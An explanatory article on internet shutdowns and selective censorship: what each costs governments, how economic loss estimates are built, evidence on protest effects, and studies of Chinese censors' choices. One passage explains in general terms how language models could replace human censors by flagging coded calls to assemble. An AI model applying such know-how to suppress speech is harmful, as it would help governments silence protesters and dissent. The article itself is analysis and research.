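# Language models and the cost of censorship: from internet shutdowns to targeted suppression

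## Forms of online censorship and what each costs a government

Online censorship is the suppression of communication over the internet by someone with power over the network or its services, usually a government or a company acting on a government's orders. Governments have long been able to cut off internet access, which affects everyone, or to have people read what others write and remove what the government dislikes, which takes a lot of labor. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that reading cheaply. It is unclear whether governments will replace shutdowns with this more precise method, which they can deny using.

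Governments face the choice between forms of censorship most acutely during protests. A government that wants to stop people from organising online, or from showing the world what its police are doing, has roughly seven options.

| Measure | Who carries it out | How precise | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout: removing all or nearly all internet access in an area | Telecom operators, on government orders | Not at all | Obvious to everyone at once |
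| Platform block | Internet providers, or a state filter on the network | One site or app, with everything on it | Obvious to its users |
| Throttling: slowing a connection or service until it is hard to use | Internet providers, or a state filter | One service or one area | Looks like a bad connection |
| Deleting posts | The platform's staff and software | A single post or account | The author usually finds out |
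| Downranking: leaving a post online but showing it to few or no people | The platform | A single post, person or topic | Hard to detect, even for the author |
| Flooding: publishing masses of other material so that the unwanted information is harder to find | State media, paid commenters, automated accounts | A topic | People see the posts but not the purpose |
| Arresting authors | Police | A single person | As public as the police want it to be |

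A shutdown is any deliberate government disruption of internet access or of a major platform, including blackouts, platform blocks and throttling. Selective censorship is the suppression of particular posts, people or topics while the rest of the network keeps working.

Governments usually combine measures. In January 2026, after protests over the economy spread from Tehran across Iran, the authorities imposed a near-total internet blackout for 20 days. They also imprisoned around 50,000 people, some of whom had only posted criticism or support for the protesters, as Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the latest annual survey by the US non-profit Freedom House.

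### Why precision depends on the platform

Disconnecting a region from the internet is technically simple. Network operators announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and when the operators in a region withdraw those announcements, outside traffic can no longer reach it. In *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023) call disconnection perhaps the crudest censorship technique but also the most effective, and say that governments normally keep it as a last resort for times of serious unrest.

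A filter inside the network can block more narrowly, but often only a whole site or service at a time. Encryption hides a page's contents from the internet provider but often leaves the site's name readable, because browsers tend to send the name unencrypted when they open a connection. The filter can then drop the connection based on that name. Filters do this with deep packet inspection, equipment that examines passing traffic to identify and block or slow particular kinds. Hall and colleagues rank it among the most expensive ways of identifying traffic, and it still cannot distinguish one encrypted post from another. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for three days because of a single project stored there.

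More selective censorship has to happen on the platform itself, where posts are readable. In China, social media companies hire the censors, while the government tells the companies what to remove and fines or otherwise penalizes those that don't comply, as the political scientist Margaret Roberts explained in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*. Chinese search engines also keep their own lists of forbidden terms, which differ slightly from one company to the next.

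A government can therefore have individual posts read and removed only on platforms that obey it. Anita Gohdes, who studies repression and technology, writes in a chapter of Ogden and Hagen's collection *Digital Repression* (2023) that censorship of individual posts is common where the state has substantial control over the popular platforms. Where people mostly use foreign services that refuse to cooperate, officials can only block the service, slow it, flood it or go after its users.

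### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts classifies censorship by how it affects people. One form is fear, which works when people know what is forbidden and how it is punished. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes Saudi Arabia's treatment of well-known online activists as an example, citing a study by Pan and Siegel. Activists whom the state had imprisoned or tortured were less likely to continue criticising it after their release. But Google searches for their names rose significantly once the arrests became known, and their followers became more hostile to the government.

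Friction makes information harder to reach without forbidding access to it. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and began sending mainland users to its unfiltered Hong Kong site. The government blocked that site and throttled other Google services, so that Gmail answered only about a quarter of requests. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Throttling may not explain the whole decline, since some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. The interviews in Roberts's doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), are better evidence of the throttling's effect. Most of the young Gmail users she met in China had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government had caused the slowness. The minority who knew kept using Google as an act of defiance.

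Flooding buries unwanted information under other content rather than removing it. Paid commenters in China write millions of posts a year, and leaked emails from a local propaganda department, which Roberts analyses in her book *Censored* (2018), show some of the reasoning behind this. The commenters' job is to prevent debate rather than win it, and some of their posts have nothing to do with politics.

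Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax on information. Most people are busy and only mildly interested in politics, so a small inconvenience is enough to put them off. In a 2015 survey of urban residents in China, only 5% had ever got round the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The rest mostly said they did not know how or had no reason to; few mentioned fear. Friction and flooding stop working when people badly want to know something, as in a sudden crisis, and mass protests are often sudden crises.

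A blackout fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is friction so heavy that everyone notices, which makes it hard for a ruler to deny that suppression happened or that the government was responsible. That deniability is most of what makes friction attractive to rulers.

### Five costs

Political scientists call the ruler's problem the dictator's dilemma. In the online version, which Jaclyn Kerr describes in another chapter of Ogden and Hagen, an open internet endangers the regime, but a regime that closes it loses money and support, so the ruler looks for a level of restriction in between. Kerr warns that this account can be too simple because it treats a government as a single rational planner. It is still useful for comparing measures, and most of what a ruler stands to lose falls into five categories.

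The most obvious cost is the money spent on the system. A blackout requires little more than an order to a handful of operators. Paying people to read posts costs more as the number of posts grows. According to Karpa and colleagues, thousands of people still did most of China's censorship by hand in the early 2010s.

A blackout causes more economic loss than selective censorship, which spares most commerce. Blackouts stop payments, deliveries and office work along with protests. This collateral damage, meaning lawful activity disrupted by a measure aimed at something else, is the best-known argument against them. Some governments have tried to reduce the loss without getting any better at reading posts. In September 2025 Russia drew up a whitelist, a register of approved services that internet providers should keep reachable during shutdowns. Iran moved to tiered access, which gives approved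 or paying users a more open connection than everyone else. By May 2026 Iranian operators were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to subscribers who agreed to surveillance.

Censorship can also provoke backlash, in the form of anger, protest or curiosity, when people notice it. *Censored* describes two experiments on this effect. The first matched pairs of Chinese social media users who had written similar posts, where censors had removed one post and left the other. The users who lost a post were more likely to continue with the same topic and more likely to complain about censorship. In the second, people who encountered a simulated block page while trying to open an article were more likely to keep reading about its subject and less likely afterwards to support regulation of the internet. Sudden blocks can also do the censor lasting damage. When China blocked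 Instagram in 2014, many users installed VPNs (software that disguises or reroutes traffic to reach blocked sites) and so discovered Twitter and other blocked services too. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) analyses this pattern. A blackout is the most visible form of censorship, but unlike a platform block, it also blocks the usual ways around it.

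Another disadvantage of each form of censorship is the amount of unwanted content it misses. A blackout lets little through, but Iran still had to jam signals from the satellite provider Starlink. Human moderators miss a lot because they read slowly and work limited hours. Fewer Chinese moderators work at weekends, and Roberts found that discussion of sensitive events lasted longer when the events fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

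Censorship also deprives a government of information. When people cannot say what they want, or are afraid to, the central government comes to depend on reports from regional officials and security services, which have their own interests. An internet blackout silences everyone, so the ruler cannot gauge public opinion just when it matters most. Selective censorship can leave useful complaints online. Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption, which helps Beijing monitor its local officials, according to research cited in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020).

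A blackout harms the economy, provokes backlash and deprives the government of information. Selective censorship by human readers reduces all three problems, but it costs a lot in wages and lets a lot of material through, because people can only read so fast.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models

Software has been taking over that reading for years, in three different ways. Suppose officials want to remove calls to gather in a city's main square on Sunday but leave complaints about food prices alone.

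A keyword filter compares each post with a list of forbidden words. It costs almost nothing to run, and adding a word takes seconds. If "square" is on the list, the filter removes an advertisement for a café on the square, which is a false positive (a harmless post wrongly flagged). It misses a coded invitation to gather, such as "lovely weather for a walk on Sunday, usual place, bring everyone", because none of those words are on the list. Platforms filter images similarly, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each picture with a database of banned ones. On WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, a picture that matches may never arrive.

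To build a trained classifier, people label thousands of posts "remove" or "keep", and a program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its scores match the labels as often as possible. The classifier then scores every new post, and the platform acts on those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted posts but also more harmless ones. A classifier can detect a suspicious combination of words even if none of them is on a list, so it might catch the invitation to a walk. But it is trained only on past examples. When protesters change their vocabulary or something unforeseen happens, people have to label new posts and train the classifier again, and a protest may be over by then.

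A language model needs no labelled examples for the task because its developers have already trained it on an enormous body of text, and then to follow instructions. The censor writes the rule in ordinary sentences, such as "flag any post that urges people to assemble, including hints and jokes, but not complaints about prices", and the model applies it to each post. To change the policy, the censor edits the rule. Since the training text covers so many kinds of writing, the model can often connect a euphemism with its meaning, though it may still miss very new slang. Each decision takes far more computing than a keyword match.

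Of the five costs, the clearest savings are on wages and missed posts, where human readers do worst. Software needs no wages and can run through the weekend, and a better grasp of meaning lets fewer posts through. Fewer false positives would also mean less disruption to ordinary business. The effect on backlash depends on what the platform does with a flagged post. However good the model is, the author will probably notice a deletion, but may not notice downranking. Models could either reduce or increase the loss of information. A model could leave grievances up and remove only the calls to act on them, and could even summarise the grievances for officials. But many people will write less once they suspect that software is monitoring everything they write. A government gets none of these savings on a platform it does not control.

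### Replacement or addition

One of two conflicting predictions is that governments will replace shutdowns with targeted censorship as it becomes cheaper. On this view, a government shuts down the internet because it cannot find and remove dangerous posts fast enough. Once it can, it has little reason to keep accepting the lost trade and public anger that shutdowns cause. Frantz and colleagues supply much of the reasoning, although they wrote before language models were widely used. They argue that indiscriminate repression risks a backlash that strengthens the opposition, whereas AI that sifts text and images lets a regime target its opponents more precisely.

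The other prediction is that governments will add precise suppression to the shutdowns they already use. A filter that works well on an ordinary day may fail in a crisis, when people try harder to find news and a single video that gets through can bring a crowd onto the street. Unlike a system that reads posts, a blackout can also stop private messages between organisers and keep footage of shootings from getting out. Gohdes recounts that during the Iranian protests of 2019 the authorities shut down the internet, used lethal force, and then threatened victims' relatives to keep them from talking once the connection came back.

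Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that relied more on digital repression also made more use of torture and imprisonment, so the new tools seemed to complement the old ones rather than replace them. This bears on shutdowns only by analogy. Their definition of digital repression already includes shutdowns, so the result cannot show whether one digital tool displaces another. York (2026) notes in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that the number of shutdowns reached a record in 2024 and another in 2025, but this does not settle the matter either. The total could rise because unrest is spreading or because more governments have learned how to shut down the internet, even while the best-equipped censors do so less often. A fairer test would follow the same government through comparable protests before and after it gained the means to read everything.

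## What internet shutdowns cost and how the figures are calculated

Most published figures for the cost of a shutdown come from multiplying the size of the economy by the share of it that runs online and by the length of the shutdown. In the best-known example, *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, West (2016) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, added up the costs of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over twelve months. He had little earlier work to build on, apart from an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that Egypt lost $90 million in its five-day blackout of 2011.

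### The Brookings formula

For a blackout, the direct loss is:

annual GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP × share of people affected

A country with a GDP of $100 billion and a digital share of 6% produces about $274 million a day, of which $16.4 million is digital, so a five-day national blackout costs about $82 million. If the blackout covers only a region with a quarter of the population, the loss is about $21 million. For a shutdown of mobile internet alone, West also multiplies by the share of people who have a mobile subscription. When a government blocks only certain apps, he replaces the digital share with 0.23%, which is what two economists thought free services such as Google and Facebook added to US GDP in 2013.

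West then adds knock-on losses, using a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. This makes the full cost 2.54 times the direct cost, or $209 million in the example. The method is crude because a ratio of jobs may not hold for money, and it is little help in estimating how much of that other work stops when the internet is down for five days.

The digital share matters just as much. West's shares come from the Boston Consulting Group and range from 1.5% of GDP in Indonesia to 12.4% in the United Kingdom. Across that range, the direct loss in the example goes from $21 million to $170 million. The shares measure spending and investment on the internet, not how much an economy depends on it. A market trader who takes payments by phone may lose a whole day's trade in a blackout, even though most of what they sell doesn't count as digital.

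Estimates can also be too high if they treat every sale that a blackout prevents as lost for good. Someone who can't order shoes on Tuesday may order them on Friday. If customers later make half of the purchases they put off, the $82 million falls to $41 million, and if they make 80%, it falls to $16 million. Other losses, such as a missed taxi ride or a missed day of freelance work, are permanent. Most shutdowns are short enough for delayed purchases to matter. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* records 916 shutdowns, 70.8% of which lasted a day or less.

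Nobody knows whether West's total is too low or too high. He calls it conservative because it leaves out lost taxes, lower productivity and damage to investor and consumer confidence, but it also counts postponed sales as lost.

### Growth statistics and phone data

Facebook, whose services governments often block, commissioned a different kind of estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) starts from earlier studies of how much a country's GDP grows when people use more mobile data or have more phone lines, a ratio economists call an elasticity. Deloitte applies this ratio in reverse, assuming that if more internet use raises output, removing it lowers output. It estimates that a day's blackout costs $23.6 million for every 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected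 one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. In three worked examples, the loss is 0.4% to 1.9% of a day's GDP, well below the 6% in the Brookings example.

Deloitte also estimates that throttling costs 0.15% of daily GDP when speeds fall by half. That is probably too low for the throttling governments use against protests, because many services stop working altogether below a certain speed. Deloitte warns that its figures may be too high for very short blackouts, because the elasticities describe longer-term effects, as people and firms come to use the internet more.

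Neither method measures what happened to an economy during an actual shutdown. This is hard to measure because shutdowns do not occur at random. A government cuts off a region when there are riots, and riots close shops whether or not the internet works. Simply comparing months with and without shutdowns would count damage from the riots as damage from the shutdown.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, tries to correct for this with its NetLoss calculator, which uses a two-stage model (Internet Society, 2025). The first stage predicts shutdowns from records of conflict, whether there was an election that month, and whether the government had imposed a shutdown in the past year. The second tests whether GDP, unemployment and foreign investment change with the predicted shutdowns, after allowing for inflation, urbanisation and lasting differences between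 countries. The model uses elections and past shutdowns as instrumental variables, meaning that they make a shutdown more likely but are assumed to have no other effect on the economy. If that assumption holds, any economic change that follows them must come from the shutdown.

It may not hold. Investors often wait for the result of a tense election before they spend, and last year's shutdown may have driven away businesses that would otherwise be trading this year. The first stage also uses conflict to predict shutdowns, but the second stage does not control for it, so the estimate could still include some of the harm done by fighting.

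NetLoss gives far smaller loss estimates than the Brookings formula. The Internet Society's example puts the loss from a ten-day blackout in India at $83 million. With the same GDP figure and the 5.6% digital share that West lists for India, the Brookings formula gives about $15.6 billion before the multiplier, nearly 190 times as much. The Internet Society assumed the key coefficient for this example, so the $83 million isn't a finding about India. Oddly, NetLoss also multiplies the loss by the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, so the estimated loss from an identical blackout is smaller in a year when governments blocked more apps.

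*The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (2018) used instrumental variables to estimate elasticities for India, then applied these estimates to each reported shutdown. This gave a loss of $3.04 billion for some 16,315 hours of shutdowns between 2012 and 2017.

A cleaner approach is to study a shutdown unrelated to unrest. On 26 September 2021 the Indian state of Rajasthan cut mobile internet from 6 am to 6 pm to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. Few Indians have a fixed line, so for most people this was a blackout. In *Free Discontinuity Regression*, Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023) compared places just inside the affected area with places just outside it, where the day should otherwise have been much the same. They counted phone location records within 150 metres of about 108,000 shops and other businesses, and compared the counts with those from the three previous Sundays. Phones in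 the blackout could still find their position by satellite, and some apps stored it and sent it later. Since nobody had published an exact map of the shutdown, the researchers also had to find its boundary, by looking for the line where activity dropped abruptly.

Activity near businesses fell by about 35% in the east of the state and 60% in the west, though the western estimate is unreliable because there were too few records. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke used earlier research on how closely movement follows output to convert the 35% into a 25% fall in economic activity. They found no rebound the next day, which counts against people merely postponing their shopping, though some may have waited longer. However, a phone's presence near a shop doesn't show that its owner bought anything. The exam, which hundreds of thousands of candidates took on only one side of the boundary, could itself have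 changed how many people went shopping.

Applied to the same imaginary country, these methods give very different answers.

| Method | Cost of a five-day national blackout, GDP of $100 billion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings formula, direct loss | $82 million | Postponed sales; offline businesses that need the internet; taxes and confidence |
| Brookings formula with multiplier | $209 million | Postponed sales; taxes and confidence |
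| Deloitte's examples | $5 million to $26 million | Differences between short and long disruptions; lasting loss of investment |
| NetLoss, with the coefficient from its illustration | $0.4 million | Differences between regions; how severe each blackout was |
| Phone locations in Rajasthan | $340 million | What people actually spent; how they adapt after the first day |

The highest figure is more than 800 times the lowest. The Rajasthan study deserves the most weight because it measured behaviour during a real blackout. It suggests that where people pay for most things by phone, the loss spreads well beyond the digital sector. But it covers only twelve hours of one Sunday. By the fifth day of a longer shutdown, shopkeepers may have found enough cash to trade, or they may have run out of stock.

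### The yearly totals

The global totals that appear in the news each January are based indirectly on the Brookings formula. The internet monitor NetBlocks turned the formula into an online calculator, and Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, applies the calculator to every large shutdown it can document. According to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2024*, the calculator uses the Brookings method for most of the world and a separate model for sub-Saharan Africa.

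| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $7.69 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Shutdowns | 167 | 212 |
| Countries | 28 | 28 |
| Hours | 70,451 | 120,095 |
| Highest national cost | Pakistan, $1.62 billion | Russia, $11.9 billion |

Russia accounts for nearly all of the increase. Without it, the 2025 total would be $7.8 billion, about the same as the global total for 2024. Of the Russian figure, $3.73 billion comes from a single measure, under which only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western websites would load. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* treats these sites as if they were down and calls the result a "high-level approximation".

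Counting rules also affect the totals. Since its 2023 edition, Top10VPN has excluded any block of a social media platform once it is a year old, assuming that people will have moved to other services by then. This rule is reasonable but distorts the trend: the estimated cost fell from $24.61 billion in 2022 to $9.13 billion in 2023, even though the Russian platform bans behind the 2022 peak were still in force. Top10VPN also counts overlapping restrictions separately, so a country's shutdown hours for a year can exceed the number of hours in that year. Its figures also change after publication. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* quoted 88,788 hours for 2024, but Top10VPN now gives 70,451 hours and the same cost.

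Top10VPN reviews VPNs, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures about shutdowns, but it publishes its estimate for each incident, so readers can check the arithmetic. The weakest part of its method, which comes from West, is using the digital share of the economy to represent everything a country does online.

### Iran in 2026

After its 20-day blackout in January 2026, Iran imposed a much longer one. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) dates it from 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, to 26 May.

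*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026), a study by a Persian-language fact-checking group, estimated the loss at $40 million a day by multiplying a daily GDP of about $1.02 billion by a digital share of 4%. By mid-April, after 66 days offline, the total had passed $2.5 billion. Other estimates were similar. The communications minister had put the daily loss in January at 5 trillion tomans, or $32 million to $38 million depending on the exchange rate. Afshin Kolahi, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, said in April that direct losses were $30 million to $40 million a day, and up to $80 million with indirect losses included. NetBlocks estimated the cost at more than $37 million a day, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.

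This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Factnameh and NetBlocks both multiply GDP by a digital share, and it is unclear how the ministry reached its number. If the digital share is 5% to 6%, as Iran International reports, Factnameh's method gives $51 million to $61 million a day. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, an official of an Iranian industry body estimated only $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses.

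At $40 million a day, the two blackouts together cost a little over $4 billion, or about 1.2% of Iran's annual GDP. But the second took place during a war, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the bombing. The owner of a Tehran clothing business told ThePrint that the job losses and recession came mainly from "the digital siege, not the bombs". He had seen the effect on his own business, but he could not have known how the wider economy would have performed during the war with the internet on.

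### Who bears the loss

All these figures measure losses to society, and the government bears only part of them. If the government in the earlier example collects 15% of GDP in taxes, a blackout that costs the country $82 million costs the treasury about $12 million. A government that relies on oil exports may lose less, because the exports continue during a blackout. West leaves taxes out of his totals, and none of the Iranian estimates includes a figure for the treasury's share of the loss.

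Shutdowns do much of their damage to people with little influence over the decision to impose them. Internet Society's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy* reports that 500,000 people lost their work during a long shutdown in Kashmir, while telecom companies lost roughly $480,000 to $600,000 a day. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 employees of small online businesses in Iran could lose their jobs and that few of them had insurance.

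A government can also protect the firms it cares about. Iran kept favoured companies and institutions online through its whitelist, and in April the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be able to sign up for paid access. But a spokesman for Iran's shopkeepers and tradespeople pointed out that a connection doesn't help a seller whose customers have none. The whitelist is more useful to banks, exporters and ministries, whose counterparts are also online or abroad.

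Some people close to a government profit from these restrictions. In 2016 Saudi Arabia blocked calls and other functions on WhatsApp, Skype and similar apps, and local media said the main reason was telecom operators' lost revenue. By West's formula, the country lost $465 million in GDP over 45 days, while the operators no longer had to compete with free calls. Blocks also create a market for tools to get around them. *Iran's Internet Blackout Economy* (Aslani, 2026), published by a site hostile to the Iranian government, describes an officially acknowledged trade in VPNs worth billions of tomans and calls it profiteering. A billion tomans was worth only about $6,400 at January's free-market rate.

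The global totals therefore overstate rulers' economic reasons for replacing shutdowns with precise censorship. If a language model let a government avoid an $82 million loss, most of the savings would go to shopkeepers, workers and customers. The ruler would gain mainly by facing less public anger. Kolahi told officials that a nationwide shutdown "creates lasting anger in society" and asked what cost-benefit analysis they had done before ordering one.

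### Effects on protest

Governments accept these losses partly because they expect a shutdown to stop people from gathering. Little good evidence exists on whether shutdowns do this, and most of it suggests the opposite.

The best-known argument concerns Egypt, where the government cut off the internet on 28 January 2011 and fell two weeks later. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, argued that the blackout helped the uprising to spread. In his model, which Slee (2011) summarises, each person in a network joins a protest once enough of their neighbours have joined, a few people need no encouragement, and everyone's threshold shifts as they watch those around them. Hassanpour argues that social media can slow this process because some people are content to follow events on a screen. In his account, which Poynter (2011) quotes, the blackout affected people who had ignored the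 unrest until then, forced Egyptians to find each other in person, often in the street, and split the revolt into many local ones as protesters found new ways to communicate. Dunn adds that the blackout hit apolitical people hardest and never fully cut off the most committed activists.

All of this is plausible, but Egypt is a single case, and the timing makes it hard to interpret. The 28th was a Friday, and activists had already called for mass marches after midday prayers, so the crowds might have grown and spread across the city even with the internet on.

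India has many more cases. In 2019 Jan Rydzak compared shutdowns with protests across Indian states and found that protests and riots increased with shutdowns. But officials cut internet access when they expect serious trouble, so shutdowns and riots would occur together even if shutdowns had no effect. NetLoss is designed to address the same problem for GDP.

*Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper, estimates how internet shutdowns in India affect unrest by comparing places that lost their connection with neighbouring places that kept it. When authorities order a district offline, the cell towers in that district stop service, but parts of it can stay online through rural towers outside the district, some of which have a range of up to 70 kilometres. Both groups of places were under the same order, given by the same officials for the same reason, so a difference in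 unrest afterwards should come from the loss of the internet. Schiller counted protests and riots in the seven days before and after each shutdown and found that riots increased where the connection went down.

This is the strongest evidence available that shutdowns backfire, but it has limits. The comparison covers only 230 subdistricts, which are in the countryside, where the long-range towers are. Schiller left out Jammu and Kashmir because people there have been through so many long shutdowns that they may have learned to organise without the internet. Some protesters may have travelled to places that still had a signal, but that would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

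A ruler might still consider such a shutdown a success, because scattered riots can be easier for the police to handle than one large, disciplined march. Some governments also want a blackout to hide what they are doing. Schiller cites Gohdes's research on the Syrian civil war, which links shutdowns to more deaths and more state repression. In Iran, the January blackout made it harder for the outside world to see a crackdown that killed thousands of civilians.

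## What governments remove when they censor selectively

A government that leaves the internet on during unrest has to decide which posts to remove. Most of what researchers know about these decisions comes from China, where platforms delete huge numbers of posts and leave traces of the deletions. In the early 2010s, a reader who followed a link to a censored blog post often found a notice that the page no longer existed or was under investigation, sometimes next to cartoon police officers.

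### Crowds rather than criticism

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used these traces to work out what the censors were looking for. During the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mostly blogs and forums, before the censors had read them, then checked whether each post was still there later. The researchers collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. In three cases the researchers watched almost in real time, most deletions came within 24 hours.

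Deletion depended much more on events than on how sensitive a topic was. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive in advance, and 16% to 17% of posts on the others. The researchers found 87 surges in posting, traced each to an event, and compared the deletion rate during the surge with the rate for the same topic at other times. Some of these events had what they call collective action potential, meaning they involved protests or crowds outside the internet, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist causes that had already brought people onto the streets. During those surges the deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by one point in surges about government policy and by four points in surges about other news.

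Posts about protests often criticise the government, so censors might still have been targeting the criticism. To check, the researchers estimated deletion rates separately for posts that supported the state and posts that criticised it. Censors removed about 80% of each kind when the posts were about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia or bombings over housing demolition in the city of Fuzhou. They removed about 10% of each kind when the posts were about the one-child policy, corruption or food prices. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes, but left up a tirade accusing another city's officials of greed and of keeping mistresses. Censors also removed many posts about a non-political rush to buy salt, set off by a rumour after the Fukushima nuclear accident that iodised salt protects against radiation.

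Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves did not fit the pattern, because censors deleted both at a high rate all the time.

Chinese censors in 2011 therefore chose posts mainly by the event they mentioned, with little regard for what each post said about it. King and colleagues think this was deliberate. Two censors would often disagree about whether a post might bring people onto the street, but they could easily agree on whether it concerned a riot.

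The 2011 data could not include posts that a website's software had held back before anyone saw them. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, including the three largest Chinese microblogs, between April and July 2013. They submitted two posts on different events from each account. The posts from half of the accounts, chosen at random, supported the government over a protest or similar event and criticised it over other news, while those from the rest did the reverse. A difference in deletion rates should therefore come from the posts and not from the kind of people who write them.

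Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference. There were only four such events, including a fight between police and villagers after officials had taken the villagers' land for a golf course. Posts about protests in Hong Kong, or about a campaign that took place only online, were no more likely to be censored than posts about ordinary political news.

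The experiment also showed that keyword filters did this job badly. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts for review, and they held 40% of all the researchers' submissions. Of the held posts, 63% never appeared, or about a quarter of all submissions. Yet the filters were barely better than chance at identifying posts about protests. If anything, they held more posts that favoured the government, because praise for an anti-corruption drive contains the word "corruption". Human censors therefore had to do the sorting. When the researchers set up a small site to learn how the software worked, the supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

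### Criticism that censors do remove

Later work suggests that censors tolerate less criticism than these results imply. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with campaigns in which the government had asked the public to comment on proposed policies. Counting requested criticism together with unsolicited criticism makes censors look more tolerant. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they concluded that only a more cautious version of the original thesis holds. The 2014 experiment is less open to this objection because some of its posts concerned scandals, such as the investigation of a provincial vice-governor, on which officials were unlikely to have invited comment.

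It is less clear whether censors tolerate criticism of the top leader. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people online used the visit to argue about corruption, poverty and the lack of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about it and found that censors deleted 18% of those critical of Xi and 14% of those supporting him, a difference too small to mean much. But this was a single publicity stunt early in Xi's rule. ChinaFile's *Weibo Whack-a-Mole* reports that in 2018, when the Communist Party moved to abolish presidential term limits, censors removed pictures of Winnie-the-Pooh, whom Xi is said to resemble, even though such pictures contain no call to gather. *Managing Digital Contention in China* describes the room for dissent online as shrinking under Xi.

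A threat to the regime's legitimacy may explain more of these cases than a threat of protest does. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) quotes Tai, who argued in a 2014 study of censorship directives that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. If so, censors could tolerate ordinary complaints about how well the Party governs, but mocking a leader who is about to abolish his own term limit comes closer to questioning the Party's right to rule.

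Some criticism may also survive because companies do not do everything the government tells them. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016) describes leaked logs from Sina, the company behind the microblog Weibo. A government relations specialist at Sina received government orders and passed them to the censorship department, whose managers turned them into instructions for staff. When a Beijing newspaper publisher threatened to resign over a propaganda order, the instruction was "This must be completely killed."

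*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) analysed leaked Weibo documents and found that Sina ignored 16% of government directives, largely because it worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. What remains online is therefore weaker evidence of what the government wants. A post may survive because Beijing finds it useful, because a company wants to keep its users, or because no censor read it. If language models made reading posts cheap, censors would miss fewer of them, but companies' commercial motives would not change.

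### Why a ruler would leave criticism up

*Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009) works out when a ruler should tolerate criticism on purpose. It assumes that a central government cannot see everything its local officials do. Their corruption costs the government money, and news reports about local abuses help it find and punish them. But unhappy people also learn from these reports how many others are unhappy, and they may revolt if the number is large enough.

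In Lorentzen's model, the country consists of many communities, each with its own official. A community is more likely to do badly when times are hard and when its official is corrupt. The government lets the press report on communities that are doing badly until the number of reports reaches a ceiling. People can count the reports to learn exactly how widespread discontent is, unless the reports have reached the ceiling, in which case people know only that discontent is at least that widespread.

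A simple example shows why the ceiling works. Suppose that to a discontented community a successful revolt is worth 1, a failed one 0 and staying quiet 0.7. The chance of success equals the share of communities that join, and before any news arrives every level of discontent from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If people knew the true level, the discontented would revolt whenever it was above 70%. If they know only that it is above a ceiling *c*, they put their chance of success at:

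⅔ × (1 + *c* + *c*²) ÷ (1 + *c*)

This accounts for a community being more likely to do badly itself when discontent is widespread. With a ceiling of 25%, the answer is exactly 0.7, so nobody gains by revolting, even if 90% of communities are in fact discontented. With a ceiling of 50%, it is 0.78, and communities revolt. The ruler should therefore allow reports up to 25%, which exposes as many corrupt officials as possible without setting off an uprising.

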